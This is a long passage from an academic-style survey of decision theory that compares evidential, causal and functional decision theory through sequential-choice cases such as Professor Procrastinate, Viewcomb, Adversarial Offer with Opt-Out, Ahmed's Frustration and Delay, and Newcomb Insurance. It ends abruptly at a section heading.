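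Berislav Marušić developed a related view in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, retells his example of someone who is considering running a marathon and has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes that she will complete the training, she seems to believe against the evidence. If she believes that she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. She is as likely to run as a well-trained runner who needs a lottery place and has a 30 per cent chance of getting one. But unlike the result of a lottery, whether she keeps training is up to her. Marušić thinks that someone who resolves to do something difficult can rationally believe, on the basis of her reasons for doing it, that she will do it, even if the evidence makes failure likely.

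The obvious reply is that this is wishful thinking. A smoker who has failed to quit seven times has learned something about quitting, and she had good reasons to stop each time. Vavova takes a middle position. She agrees that a deliberating person should not bet against herself as a bookmaker would, because she would be treating something that is up to her as if it weren't. But Vavova thinks the record should affect how a person pursues her goal. A smoker who ignores how hard it is to quit may try without support, or at a very stressful time, and fail for that reason.

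The charge of evasion is much stronger against predicting tonight's choice than against predicting next week's. If the drinker thinks "I always give in, so I'll give in tonight", she lets a forecast replace a decision she could make now. But she can't make next week's decision now, however sincerely she resolves to refuse. Asking what she would probably do next week if she drank tonight helps her compare drinking with abstaining while tonight's choice is still open.

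Trusting her resolution can also make drinking tonight look better. Suppose she resolves to refuse next week and is therefore certain that she will. The probability of later restraint is then 1 whatever she does tonight, so d is 0, and EDT values drinking at 2 and restraint at 1. Someone who keeps putting off stopping until next week reasons this way. Her record might show that she seldom kept such resolutions when she drank after making them, and usually kept them when she refused. If she ignored the record, she would miss the one fact that could give her an evidential reason to refuse tonight.

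### Professor Procrastinate

In 1986, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced the best-known example of a choice that depends on one's own later conduct. Professor Procrastinate has been invited to review a book, and he is the best person to do it. It would be best for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which would be worse than letting someone else do it.

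Actualism is the view that he should judge each present option by what would in fact happen if he took it, including what he would later do. On this view, he should decline. Possibilism is the view that he should do his part in the best course open to him over time. He can accept and then write the review, so on this view he should accept.

Critics of actualism complain that it lets an invited reviewer use his own laziness as an excuse. Jackson and Pargetter can reply that he still ought to accept the invitation and write the review, and that he is at fault for being someone who wouldn't. Critics of possibilism point out that following it would leave the book without a review. The disagreement is partly about what "ought" refers to, but actualism seems the better guide to answering the invitation, because possibilism would have him rely on an act that he won't perform.

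If a reviewer isn't sure whether he would write a review he had agreed to, his record is useful. Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. He should accept only if the probability that he will write the review, given that he accepts, is above 0.5. If he has finished 30 per cent of the reviews he agreed to write, and this one is typical, accepting is worth only 3.

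EDT and CDT agree about Professor Procrastinate, because he can't write the review for this journal unless he accepts, so his present choice affects what he can do later. In the running example, the drinker can refuse next week whatever she does tonight. Her best course over the two evenings is to drink tonight and refuse next week, which is worth 2, so she should drink tonight according to possibilism. She should also drink according to actualism, since by assumption she would do the same thing next week whether or not she drinks tonight. Neither view gives d any weight. The Professor Procrastinate case gives us good reason to predict our later actions, but not to treat a present choice as evidence about them.

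### The later action as someone else's

If the drinker may predict her later action, she still has to decide how to include it in her calculation. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* holds that her future acts are like another agent's. If so, she can't choose tonight a plan that covers both evenings, just as one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can't choose for both. Evaluating whole plans can therefore lead to a different recommendation than evaluating tonight's options, even if her basic preferences never change.

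Under CDT, next week's choice is then one of the circumstances in which she acts tonight, so she drinks. But treating her later self as another person doesn't commit her to CDT. The psychological twins are separate people too, and an evidential decision theorist could accept the comparison and still restrain herself whenever d exceeds 0.5.

### The later action as part of a policy

A policy specifies what an agent will do in every situation she might meet. Everitt, Leike and Hutter define two forms of EDT for sequences of choices. In the action-based form, the agent works out what she is likely to observe next given her past and her next act. In the policy-based form, she also takes into account what her policy specifies for later, including for situations that may never arise.

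The policy-based and action-based forms give different results in a case where a parasite makes its hosts ill and also attracts them to cats. An agent who may later meet a kitten can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Under the policy-based form, she plans not to pet any kitten she meets, takes this plan as evidence that she is healthy, and doesn't see the doctor. Under the action-based form, she draws no conclusion about the parasite until she meets a kitten, so she pays for the test. Under CDT, she pays for the test and also pets any kitten she meets.

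A version with drinking shows what is troubling about the policy-based form. Suppose again that restrained and indulgent types are equally common, and that restrained types refuse a drink on 90 per cent of evenings and indulgent types on 10 per cent. An indulgent type will lose 10 this week unless she pays 3 for counselling, which prevents the loss and changes nothing else. The drinker doesn't know her type, and paying is no evidence about it. Her policy is to refuse next week's drink.

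- In the action-based form, the probability that she is the indulgent type is 0.5. The expected loss without counselling is 5, so she pays.
- In the policy-based form, she counts next week's refusal as evidence now. The probability that she is the indulgent type falls to 0.1 and the expected loss to 1, so she doesn't pay.

The agent has taken comfort from a refusal that hasn't happened yet. This would be reasonable if she could be sure that she would refuse, but her policy is only a plan, and a plan to refuse a drink is much less informative than a refusal.

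In the running example, the two forms agree because both take the agent's later acts from her policy and work backwards from the last choice. Neither uses the probability that she will follow the policy, so d doesn't enter the calculation. Drinking tonight is better by 1, whatever the policy prescribes for next week. The action-based form gives the usual result of 2d − 1 only if next week's restraint is treated as something she will observe, like another person's act.

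The result would be different if her policy had to prescribe the same act on both evenings. She would then refuse, because always refusing is worth 1 and always drinking is worth 0. Everitt and colleagues don't impose this restriction. In their model a policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, so it can prescribe a different act on each evening. They also prove that CDT's recommendation is the same whether she considers one act or a whole policy, because in CDT her own acts are never evidence.

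### The later action as an output of the same procedure

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a rival to both EDT and CDT. *Functional Decision Theory* presents a decision as the output of a procedure, much as 12 is the output of adding 5 and 7. An agent who follows FDT chooses the output that would have the best results, taking into account everything that depends on it. If a predictor has worked out what her procedure will output, the prediction depends on that output, so FDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. But the agent ignores anything merely correlated with the output. In XOR Blackmail, whether she has termites doesn't depend on the output, so she refuses to pay.

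In the running example, let w be the probability that next week's choice will come from the same procedure as tonight's, in circumstances similar enough for the output to be the same. If it doesn't, suppose that she will restrain herself next week with probability q whatever the output is tonight. Then:

- Restraint is worth 2 × [w + (1 − w)q] − 1.
- Indulgence is worth 2 × (1 − w)q.

The difference is 2w − 1, so FDT favours restraint when w exceeds 0.5. EDT's rule looks similar, but w and d can differ widely. If people differ only in the strength of their cravings and act on them, d could be 0.64 while w is 0. EDT would then favour restraint and FDT the drink. If she will reason to the same conclusion on both evenings, w and d will both be high.

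Even a careful reasoner may have a low w, because the two evenings aren't identical. Next week she will remember what she did tonight, and there may be no third evening to consider. A procedure that can tell the evenings apart could recommend drinking tonight and refusing next week, which is worth 2, and FDT would rank that above refusing twice. FDT favours refusing tonight only if her procedure treats the two evenings as the same problem.

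It is also unclear when two choices count as outputs of one procedure. Two copies of a computer program are an easy case, but a person whose mood and memories have changed over a week is a harder one. Everitt and colleagues accept that their own causal diagrams leave out logical links between identical programs, and they report that nobody had yet explicitly formalised timeless and updateless decision theory, two forerunners of FDT. Records of what people did on two evenings wouldn't settle the question for the drinker, because they don't show how much of the agreement between the choices came from a shared procedure.

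## Paying now because of a choice expected later

A person may expect to make a later choice that she now thinks is bad. Paying now to avoid that choice, or to face it in different circumstances, can then be worthwhile. Decision theorists have described several cases in which following EDT or CDT leads someone to pay for this reason, and critics of each theory treat the payment as an objection to it. Few of these cases include an evidential link between the person's own two choices, but they show how each theory uses a forecast of a later choice.

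### Paying not to look in the box

In Viewcomb, a variant of Newcomb's problem that Wells discusses, the person may look inside the opaque box before she chooses. She must pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor forecast only whether she would take one box or both, not whether she would look.

As in the variant where the person pays $1 to keep the contents hidden, looking causally affects her later choice by changing what she knows. Under EDT, she will take both boxes if she looks and only the opaque box if she doesn't. She can foresee this, and each of these later choices is evidence about what the predictor put in the box. With a 90 per cent accurate predictor, EDT therefore assigns looking an expected value of $101,000, the usual figure for two-boxing, and not looking $900,000 minus the fee, so she will pay up to $799,000 not to look. These figures assume that the predictor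 is equally accurate about people who look and people who don't. Since her later choice depends on whether she looks, a predictor who correctly predicts that choice must in effect have foreseen whether she would look.

Someone who follows CDT looks for free and takes both boxes. She wouldn't pay to avoid looking, even if she expected to follow EDT when she chose. She treats the contents as fixed, so not looking would only cost her the fee and the $1,000 in the transparent box.

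Paying to stay ignorant conflicts with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that gathering more evidence before a decision is always rational if it costs almost nothing. It also opens EDT to the charge of managing the news, which Isaacs and Levinstein examine. But Wells doesn't think the case shows that EDT makes people poor. Unless the fee is enormous, followers of EDT are still much richer than followers of CDT. Someone who looked and then took only the opaque box, even when it was empty, would do better still on average, but almost nobody thinks that is a sensible way to choose.

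### The coin toss and the light

Wells wanted a case in which everyone has the same opportunities and followers of EDT still end up poorer. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The person can buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free. Paying has no advantage, since the contents are the same either way.

A predictor has forecast whether she will buy the box, and has set a light according to the forecast and the contents:

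- If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expected her to take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the invoice and the predictor expected her to buy it, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tossed a second coin to set the light.

She can look at the light before deciding about the box, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking. The predictor didn't forecast whether she would pay.

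Suppose the predictor expects 400 people to buy and another 400 to take the box for free. On average, they will face these boxes:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to buy | 100 cheques | 100 cheques, 200 invoices |
| Expected to take it for free | 200 cheques, 100 invoices | 100 invoices |

If the predictor is never wrong, someone who sees that the light is on and buys must be in the top left cell, so she gains $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If she takes the box for free, she has a two-thirds chance of the cheque. The expected values under EDT are as follows:

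| | She buys the box | She takes it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

EDT recommends buying in both cases, by $333. For a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, Wells's appendix gives $2,900 against $2,700 with the light on, and −$3,700 against −$3,900 with it off. Before rounding, the difference is about $224 in both cases. But if the predictor is right less than about 96.8 per cent of the time, EDT recommends taking the box for free whether the light is on or off, and there is no reason to pay the fee.

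Before she sees the light, neither choice is evidence about the contents, because a fair coin determined them. Buying is worth 0.5 × $3,000 − 0.5 × $7,000 = −$2,000, and taking the box for free is worth 0.5 × $6,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,000. So she hopes she won't buy, but knows she will if she sees the light. Paying the $2,000 fee reduces her expected loss from $2,000 to $1,000, so EDT recommends paying it. Someone who follows CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

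As in Viewcomb, the first choice affects the second causally, by changing what she knows. Seeing the light creates the evidential link between the second choice and the contents, much as the letter does in XOR Blackmail.

Buyers do a little better than people who take the box for free in each row of the table, whether the light is on or off, but they do worse overall. Buyers see the light on only a quarter of the time, while people who take the box for free see it on three quarters of the time, so a much larger share of buyers are in the light-off row, where results are worse. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox.

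Frank Arntzenius had earlier proposed a case against EDT involving bets on baseball. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90 per cent of their games. Before each game, the person must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox, and a perfect predictor first tells her whether she will win her bet. The Red Sox bet pays more if she wins and costs less if she loses, so under EDT she bets on the Red Sox whatever the predictor tells her, and loses an average of 70 cents a game. Wells adds the option of paying a small fee beforehand to silence the predictor, and she would take it.

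However, someone who follows CDT would pay too. Suppose the predictor tells her she will lose her bet. Whichever team she expects to bet on, she infers that it will lose, and the other team looks better. She can't count on betting on the Yankees every time, so she pays for silence and ends up no richer than a follower of EDT. The coin toss with the light avoids this difficulty because, under CDT, taking the box for free is better by $3,000 whatever she believes about its contents.

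### Whether the comparison is fair

One reply to Wells is that followers of EDT lose money only because they can't bind themselves. If a person could settle at the first stage that she would look at the light and then take the box for free, EDT would recommend doing so. Wells points out that followers of CDT can't bind themselves either, and they still do better, so this can't explain the difference. He also thinks it counts against EDT that its followers would choose to follow CDT in this problem if they could. That choice would make sense if they expected to become irrational or to change their values between the two stages, but they expect neither.

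In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Arif Ahmed defends EDT by arguing that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which his main claim is true. Ahmed says there are four decision problems one could build from the example, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) reports Ahmed's objection that the two agents aren't in the same position at the first stage. One knows she will follow EDT later and the other knows she will follow CDT, so they have different evidence about a later choice that matters to the present one.

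Ahmed is right that CDT and EDT agree about the fee. Under both, she should pay it if she expects to buy the box after seeing the light, but not if she expects to take it for free. Someone who follows CDT now but expects to switch to EDT by the second stage would also pay.

Weatherson answers that the same objection would undermine the usual argument for one-boxing. In Newcomb's problem, someone who follows EDT expects the opaque box to be full and someone who follows CDT expects it to be empty. If such differences in belief make it unfair to compare their winnings, then the wealth of one-boxers doesn't support EDT, although Ahmed thinks it does.

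Weatherson also describes a game in which, he argues, the difference in winnings can't come from different beliefs. A fair coin lands, and only the player sees the result. She says "Up" or "Down", and a predictor who hears her guesses how the coin landed. The predictor has already forecast, almost perfectly, what she would say after heads and what she would say after tails. Her payoffs are:

| | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
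|---|---|---|
| Heads, she says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she says Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, any sensible theory recommends Up, and the predictor knows this. If the predictor expects her to say Up after tails as well, her word carries no information and the predictor guesses at random. The predictor also guesses at random if she says something unexpected. After tails, her expected payoffs are therefore:

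| | Predictor expected Up after tails | Predictor expected Down after tails |
|---|---|---|
| She says Up | 34 | 40 |
| She says Down | 22 | 44 |

Because the predictor is so accurate, EDT compares 34 with 44 and recommends Down. If she follows EDT, she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Gallow's version of CDT effectively adds up each row and recommends Up, since 74 is more than 66. If she follows Gallow's version, the predictor always guesses at random, and her average payoff is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

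The player makes only one choice, so she has no later choice to predict. Weatherson's claim that her beliefs after tails are the same whichever theory she follows seems slightly too strong, because a player who knows her own theory can guess which forecast the predictor made. But neither rule uses that guess. EDT uses probabilities given each word, and Gallow's rule uses only the four payoffs.

The result doesn't hold for every version of CDT, since some of them agree with EDT about what to say after tails. It also depends on the size of the 400 payoff. If that payoff were any positive number below 60, EDT would do better on average, even though the payoff matters only after heads, when both theories recommend the same word. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't appeal to average winnings, not that EDT is wrong. This also weakens Wells's use of average winnings against EDT. His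 remaining argument is that EDT advises paying $2,000 to avoid free information.

### Paying to avoid an offer

Followers of CDT can also end up paying to avoid a choice. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The seller, whose predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, has put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy.

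Whichever box he buys contains $3 with a probability of only 0.25, so on average he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. EDT recommends buying neither. CDT recommends buying one, for the following reasons:

1. He can't influence the forecast, so he uses his probabilities for the contents before taking his own choice into account.
2. The seller can't have expected him to buy both boxes. The probabilities that she expected him to buy the first box and that she expected him to buy the second therefore add up to at most 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or less.
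3. For that box, the probability that it contains $3 is at least 0.5, so buying it is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Once he has paid, he can learn from his choice, and he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The seller could make money from such a buyer with a much weaker record. If she were right 55 per cent of the time and put $2.10 in a box instead of $3, a buyer using CDT would still expect to gain at least $0.05 from buying one of the boxes, but would lose about $0.055 on average.

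In Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the buyer knows on Monday that he will get this offer on Tuesday. The seller made her forecast on Sunday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if he pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. If he expects to follow CDT on Tuesday, he expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He is then certain to lose $0.20, which he could have kept by declining both offers.

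Since the seller forecast only Tuesday's choice, her track record doesn't link Monday's choice to Tuesday's, and his payment affects Tuesday only by removing the offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer also note that he doesn't have to follow CDT on Monday to pay. Someone who followed EDT on Monday and expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. As with the fee for not seeing the light, the expected later choice makes the payment worthwhile.

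In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying a box. On his version of the theory, a choice must still look best at the moment of choosing. Buying either box fails this test, because deciding to buy a box is evidence that it is empty. Declining both also fails, because it is evidence that both are full. The buyer should therefore remain undecided, and something other than a rational decision will determine what he does. If the seller can foresee that he will be undecided but not which box he will end up with, she guesses right half the time. He then makes $0.50 on average, so he has no reason to pay on Monday.

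If she can also foresee how his indecision ends, Schwarz thinks buying neither box is intuitively better, but allows that someone might say rationality gives no advice. In that case, paying $0.20 makes sense for someone who expects to buy a box anyway. This seems right, and it means the mistake is Tuesday's purchase. If a man knows he will make a bad purchase on Tuesday and can't stop himself, paying a little less to avoid it is a good decision.

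### When Monday's choice is evidence about Tuesday's

In a variant of this case, the buyer isn't sure what he will do on Tuesday, and his choice on Monday is evidence about it. If he would buy a box with probability b, declining Monday's offer costs him $0.25b on average, so declining is better than paying $0.20 only if b is below 0.8.

Suppose that in weeks when the seller doesn't come on Monday, 90 per cent of people buy a box on Tuesday. In weeks when she does come, 70 per cent of those who decline her offer buy one. The rate is lower because people who are wary of bad bargains tend both to keep their 20 cents on Monday and not to buy a box on Tuesday, not because declining makes anyone less likely to buy. Suppose also that the seller predicts correctly for 75 per cent of the buyers in each group.

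- CDT uses the 90 per cent figure, because declining has no influence on what sort of person he is. The expected cost of declining is 0.9 × $0.25 = $0.225, so he pays.
- EDT uses the 70 per cent figure. The expected cost of declining is 0.7 × $0.25 = $0.175, so he declines.

These figures are possible only if at most a third of people decline. If exactly a third do, everyone who pays would have bought a box if they had faced the offer, so their probability of later restraint, meaning leaving the boxes alone, would have been 0. The probability for those who decline is 0.3, so d is 0.3. That would be too low for EDT to recommend restraint in the running example, but it is enough here because the stakes are different.

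People who decline lose 17.5 cents on average, and people who pay lose 20. A defender of EDT can cite this difference as a reason to decline. But everyone who paid would have lost 25 cents on average by declining, so a defender of CDT can reply that they were right to pay, and that those who declined did better only because more of them were wary. The same dispute arises over Newcomb's problem, but here it disappears if the buyer already knows how he will choose on Tuesday, because the two theories then use the same probability.

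### Refusing a free $1,000

In the last two cases, the first choice either removed the second or gave evidence about it. In *Frustration and Delay*, Ahmed describes a case where it does neither. One of two boxes, A and B, contains $1,000,000 and the other is empty. The person can take either box now, or take $1,000 now and choose between the boxes in five minutes.

Five minutes ago, a brain scan forecast which box she would eventually take, and someone put the million in the other one. The probability that the scan is right is close to 1, no matter when she chooses. The scan didn't forecast whether she would take the $1,000. People take it equally often whichever box their scan forecast, and taking it has no effect on which box they choose. Taking the $1,000 is therefore neither a cause nor a sign of anything else she cares about.

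It seems obvious that she should take it, but CDT recommends refusing it. If the scan is right 99 per cent of the time, the outcomes are these:

| | Scan forecast A | Scan forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes box A now | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Takes box B now | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes $1,000 and chooses later | $11,000 on average | $11,000 on average |

The bottom row is $1,000 plus a 1 per cent chance of the million, which is worth $11,000 in total. Under CDT, she values taking a box now by her probability that the million is in it, ignoring what taking it would indicate. Her probabilities for the two boxes add up to 1, so at least one box has a probability of 0.5 or more and is worth at least $500,000, far more than $11,000. If the scan is right with probability c, delaying is worth $1,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000,000, so under CDT she refuses the $1,000 whenever c is above 0.501.

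Under EDT, if the two forecasts are equally common, taking either box now is worth $10,000 and delaying is worth $11,000, so she takes the $1,000.

Ahmed considers the objection that this must misrepresent CDT. Suppose she thinks the million is more likely to be in box B. Taking the $1,000 won't change her mind, so in five minutes CDT will still recommend box B, and she will have an extra $1,000. It seems CDT should prefer this to taking box B now. Ahmed answers that taking the $1,000 and then box B isn't one of her present options. If she takes the $1,000 now, she leaves the choice of box to her later self, who she expects will pick the empty box 99 per cent of the time.

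Versions of CDT that require her to deliberate until her beliefs settle give the same result. Ahmed shows that no settled state gives any probability to taking the $1,000. By stipulation, the scan reliably predicts the box she actually takes. If it couldn't predict how an undecided person would end up choosing, she could expect to find the million half the time after a delay, so the delay would be worth $501,000 and CDT would recommend it.

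James Joyce defends CDT in a related problem, in which the person can pay to have a coin choose a box unpredictably. If she thinks each box is equally likely to contain the million, either box already gives her a 50 per cent chance, so she would be paying for a chance she already has. Ahmed replies that this defence can't explain why she should refuse the $1,000. By Joyce's standard, if she takes the $1,000, the boxes will still offer chances just as good in five minutes, and she will have the $1,000 as well.

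Followers of CDT can explain their losses in Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor tends to give them an empty box. They can't easily explain this loss the same way, because people who delay and people who don't face the same arrangement, with the million in the box that the scan didn't predict they would choose. Both groups find the million about 1 per cent of the time, and those who delay are $1,000 richer. The case therefore seems to pass the test of equal opportunity that Wells uses against EDT. Weatherson's warning about average winnings still applies, but Ahmed's argument depends only on the premise that refusing money is irrational when the sole effect of taking it would be to make the person richer, not on averages.

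### Present and later choices under CDT

An agent who follows CDT refuses the $1,000 because the theory treats present and later choices differently. When she considers taking a box now, she ignores the evidence that her choice would provide about the scan. When she considers choosing a box in five minutes, she treats that choice as a possible result of what she does now, and uses all the evidence about how it is likely to turn out. The scan's 99 per cent record therefore counts only against choosing later. In a passage that Ahmed quotes, Joyce accepts this and says that "CDT assesses future acts using their current news values", as it does anything else outside the agent's present control.

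The same act can therefore look good or bad depending on when she controls it. If she could fix both steps now, CDT would recommend taking the $1,000 and then the likelier box, a plan it would value at $501,000 or more. In Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, a buyer who could fix Tuesday's choice on Monday would no longer pay the $0.20. He would instead commit to buying a box, because CDT would value that as a present option worth at least $0.50. The purchase loses $0.25 on average, so being able to bind himself would leave him slightly worse off than paying the $0.20.

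In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz defends the asymmetry by comparing a later self to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A person should make the most of the decision she faces now, so a better sequence of acts is irrelevant if part of it is in the future. Schwarz argues this for a two-stage bet called Newcomb Insurance, but the reasoning also applies to the boxes. The person can't now make her later self choose the right box, so she has to rely on a forecast of what that self will do.

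The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma is less convincing when the person wants the same thing at both times. Schwarz makes a similar point about Gallow's Utility Cycle. In that case, the person takes one of three boxes and can then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one. A reliable predictor has forecast both choices and filled the boxes so that, whatever it forecast, the next box is worth $100 more than the one she holds. CDT recommends the exchange. But if the predictor foresaw the exchange, the box she ends up with is worth nothing, and she has lost $60. Someone who follows EDT keeps her first box and breaks even.

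Gallow compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which people who each act reasonably ruin something they share. Schwarz objects that no such tragedy can arise among people who all care only about the same total, as her earlier and later selves do. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor gives followers of EDT better boxes. That explanation doesn't apply to Ahmed's case, where taking the $1,000 has no connection with how anyone filled the boxes.

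Control still matters, but having more of it can leave a person worse off. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a case in which a person who could choose for both stages at once would do worse than one who had to choose separately, because the predictor would have foreseen her choice and given her worse options. So it isn't surprising in general that planning ahead and acting step by step can lead to different choices.

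But the argument from control supports only half of the asymmetry. It explains why she should use all her evidence about the later choice, since she can't make that choice now, but not why she should ignore what her present choice indicates. To justify ignoring it, a defender of CDT needs the original argument for two-boxing, that a person shouldn't choose an act for what it merely indicates. An evidential decision theorist can accept everything Schwarz says about control and still take the $1,000.

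In Ahmed's case, the agent ends up trusting herself now but not in five minutes, although her beliefs, desires and predictability are the same at both times. That is a strange reason to refuse $1,000, but defenders of CDT may accept it. Spencer observes in *An argument against causal decision theory* that most of them are unconvinced by such counterexamples and distrust the intuitions behind them.

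*Frustration and Delay* also discusses a related case from Spencer, Two Rooms. In its second stage, a person chooses between two boxes and an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in a box that he doesn't expect her to take. CDT recommends a box, since at least one of them seems to have an even chance of containing the $100, but she will probably find it empty. In the first stage, she can pay $5 to bind herself to take the envelope. Paying makes the later choice certain, so its effect is causal. If she knows that she will follow CDT, she pays and ends up with $35, although she could have had $40 by not paying and then taking the envelope. Spencer's objection relies on the principle that a rational person prefers making a larger sum available to guaranteeing a smaller one. Ahmed's argument needs neither this principle nor the assumption that she knows which theory she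 will follow later.

Under CDT, a buyer can't use a choice as evidence while making it, but he can afterwards. In the variant with the evidential link, suppose a buyer who follows CDT declines the seller's offer on Monday by mistake. He can now treat his refusal as evidence, and his probability of buying a box on Tuesday falls from 90 to 70 per cent. If the seller repeats the offer an hour later and the buyer has learned nothing else, CDT recommends declining it, because the expected loss on Tuesday has fallen from 22.5 cents to 17.5.

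## Betting on whether an earlier choice was predicted

The buyer who declined by mistake could use his refusal as evidence an hour later, although under CDT he had to ignore it while he was deciding. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed bases an objection to CDT on this difference in how it treats a choice someone is making and one she has already made. His main example is Newcomb Insurance, in which a person makes a choice like the one in Newcomb's problem and then bets on whether the predictor predicted it correctly.

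### Newcomb Insurance

This time the transparent box is empty. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise, so taking the second box never adds any money by itself. After she chooses, but before anyone opens the opaque box, she must make one of two bets:

- Betting that the predictor was right wins $25 if that is true and loses $75 if it isn't.
- Betting that the predictor was wrong wins $75 if that is true and loses $25 if it isn't.

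Her total winnings are as follows:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes, bets the predictor was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-boxes, bets the predictor was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-boxes, bets the predictor was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-boxes, bets the predictor was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

We work backwards from the bet. Let r be the probability that the predictor was right, given what she chose. Betting that the predictor was right has an expected value of 25r − 75(1 − r) = 100r − 75, and the other bet has an expected value of 75 − 100r. She should bet that the predictor was right whenever r is above 0.75. EDT and CDT give the same answer here because her first choice is in the past and neither bet is evidence about whether the predictor foresaw it.

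At the first stage, she knows that she will bet on the predictor. Let p be her probability that the predictor expected one-boxing. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth 125p − 75(1 − p) = 200p − 75 dollars, and two-boxing is worth $25 whatever p is. One-boxing is therefore better if p is above 0.5, and worse if p is below it. Settling on either option makes her more confident that the predictor expected it, so each decision supports itself. CDT therefore allows both, and she ends up in the first or third row of the table.

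One option dominates another if it gives a better result whatever the circumstances. The fourth row dominates the first, and the second row dominates the third, by $50 in every case. So whichever pair of choices she makes, she knows of another pair that would have left her $50 richer.

This is awkward for CDT because the usual argument for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is that it dominates one-boxing. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz states the principle behind that argument, which is that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this principle for single acts should also accept it for sequences of acts, so if CDT allows people to violate it for sequences, its defenders have no good reason to rely on it for single acts.

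A follower of EDT also takes one box and bets on the predictor, which is worth $123 on average if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. She too chooses a dominated pair, but she never accepted the principle against doing so. The objection is that the standard argument for two-boxing seems to rule out these choices. It does not depend on CDT making people poor, since someone who follows CDT may make exactly the same choices.

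### Ahmed's argument against a special perspective

Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, blames the idea that a person sees the acts she is considering from a special point of view, from which evidential links that are plain to an observer either disappear or don't matter. For Newcomb Insurance, the argument can be set out as follows:

1. Once she has taken one box, her choice is evidence for her that the predictor expected it, and she should bet accordingly.
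2. She learns nothing relevant between choosing and betting.
3. So her choice was already evidence about the prediction while she was considering it, and it should have counted then too.

Premise 2 isn't true of someone who is undecided until the last moment, because she learns which choice she made. That might raise her probability that the predictor expected one-boxing from 0.5 to 0.99. But Schwarz, who defends CDT, accepts that if she has firmly decided to take one box and knows it, her desires and her beliefs about the world could stay exactly the same from the first stage to the second. Only her beliefs about what time it is would change.

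The first two premises give good reason to think that the link exists for her as well as for onlookers, which is a problem for Ramsey's view that a person's present choice is, for her, irrelevant to anything in the past. It would be strange if the link began when she picked up the box. But Weirich (2015), in a review with the same title as Ahmed's book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, points out that CDT isn't committed to Ramsey's view. A causal decision theorist can accept that the link exists but deny that it is a reason to take one box.

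She can also explain how CDT uses the evidence. Once she has settled on one box, her probability that the predictor expected one-boxing is 0.99, and she uses that figure both to compare the boxes and to choose a bet. Unlike EDT, CDT doesn't switch to a different figure when she considers what two-boxing would be worth. When she chooses a bet, EDT doesn't switch figures either, because neither bet would be evidence of a different prediction. The inference from the premises to the claim that her choice should have counted therefore assumes that the probability of a prediction should vary with the option she is evaluating, which is the original disagreement between EDT and CDT.

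Weirich also describes Ahmed's Psycho-Insurance, which comes closer to showing that CDT leads to a loss. Pressing a button costs $1 if the predictor expected it and wins $1 if not. The person can then bet $1.50, to win $0.50, that the predictor was right about the button. The results are:

| | Predictor expected pressing | Predictor expected not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Presses and bets | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
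| Presses, doesn't bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Doesn't press, bets | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Doesn't press or bet | $0 | $0 |

If the predictor is right more than 75 per cent of the time, she will bet whether or not she pressed the button. She knows this and feels sure that she will press, so she expects to lose $0.50 by pressing and nearly $1.50 by not pressing. CDT then allows her to press and bet, which guarantees a loss of $0.50, although she would have lost nothing if she had done neither. Ahmed argues more generally that CDT can lead to guaranteed losses in a sequence of choices.

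She can avoid this loss without giving up CDT by settling on not pressing. That decision also supports itself, and with a 90 per cent accurate predictor it is worth $0.30 on average. Weirich assumes that a follower of CDT would make that decision. But her choices would still be dominated, since pressing without betting pays $0.50 more in either case.

### The reply from control

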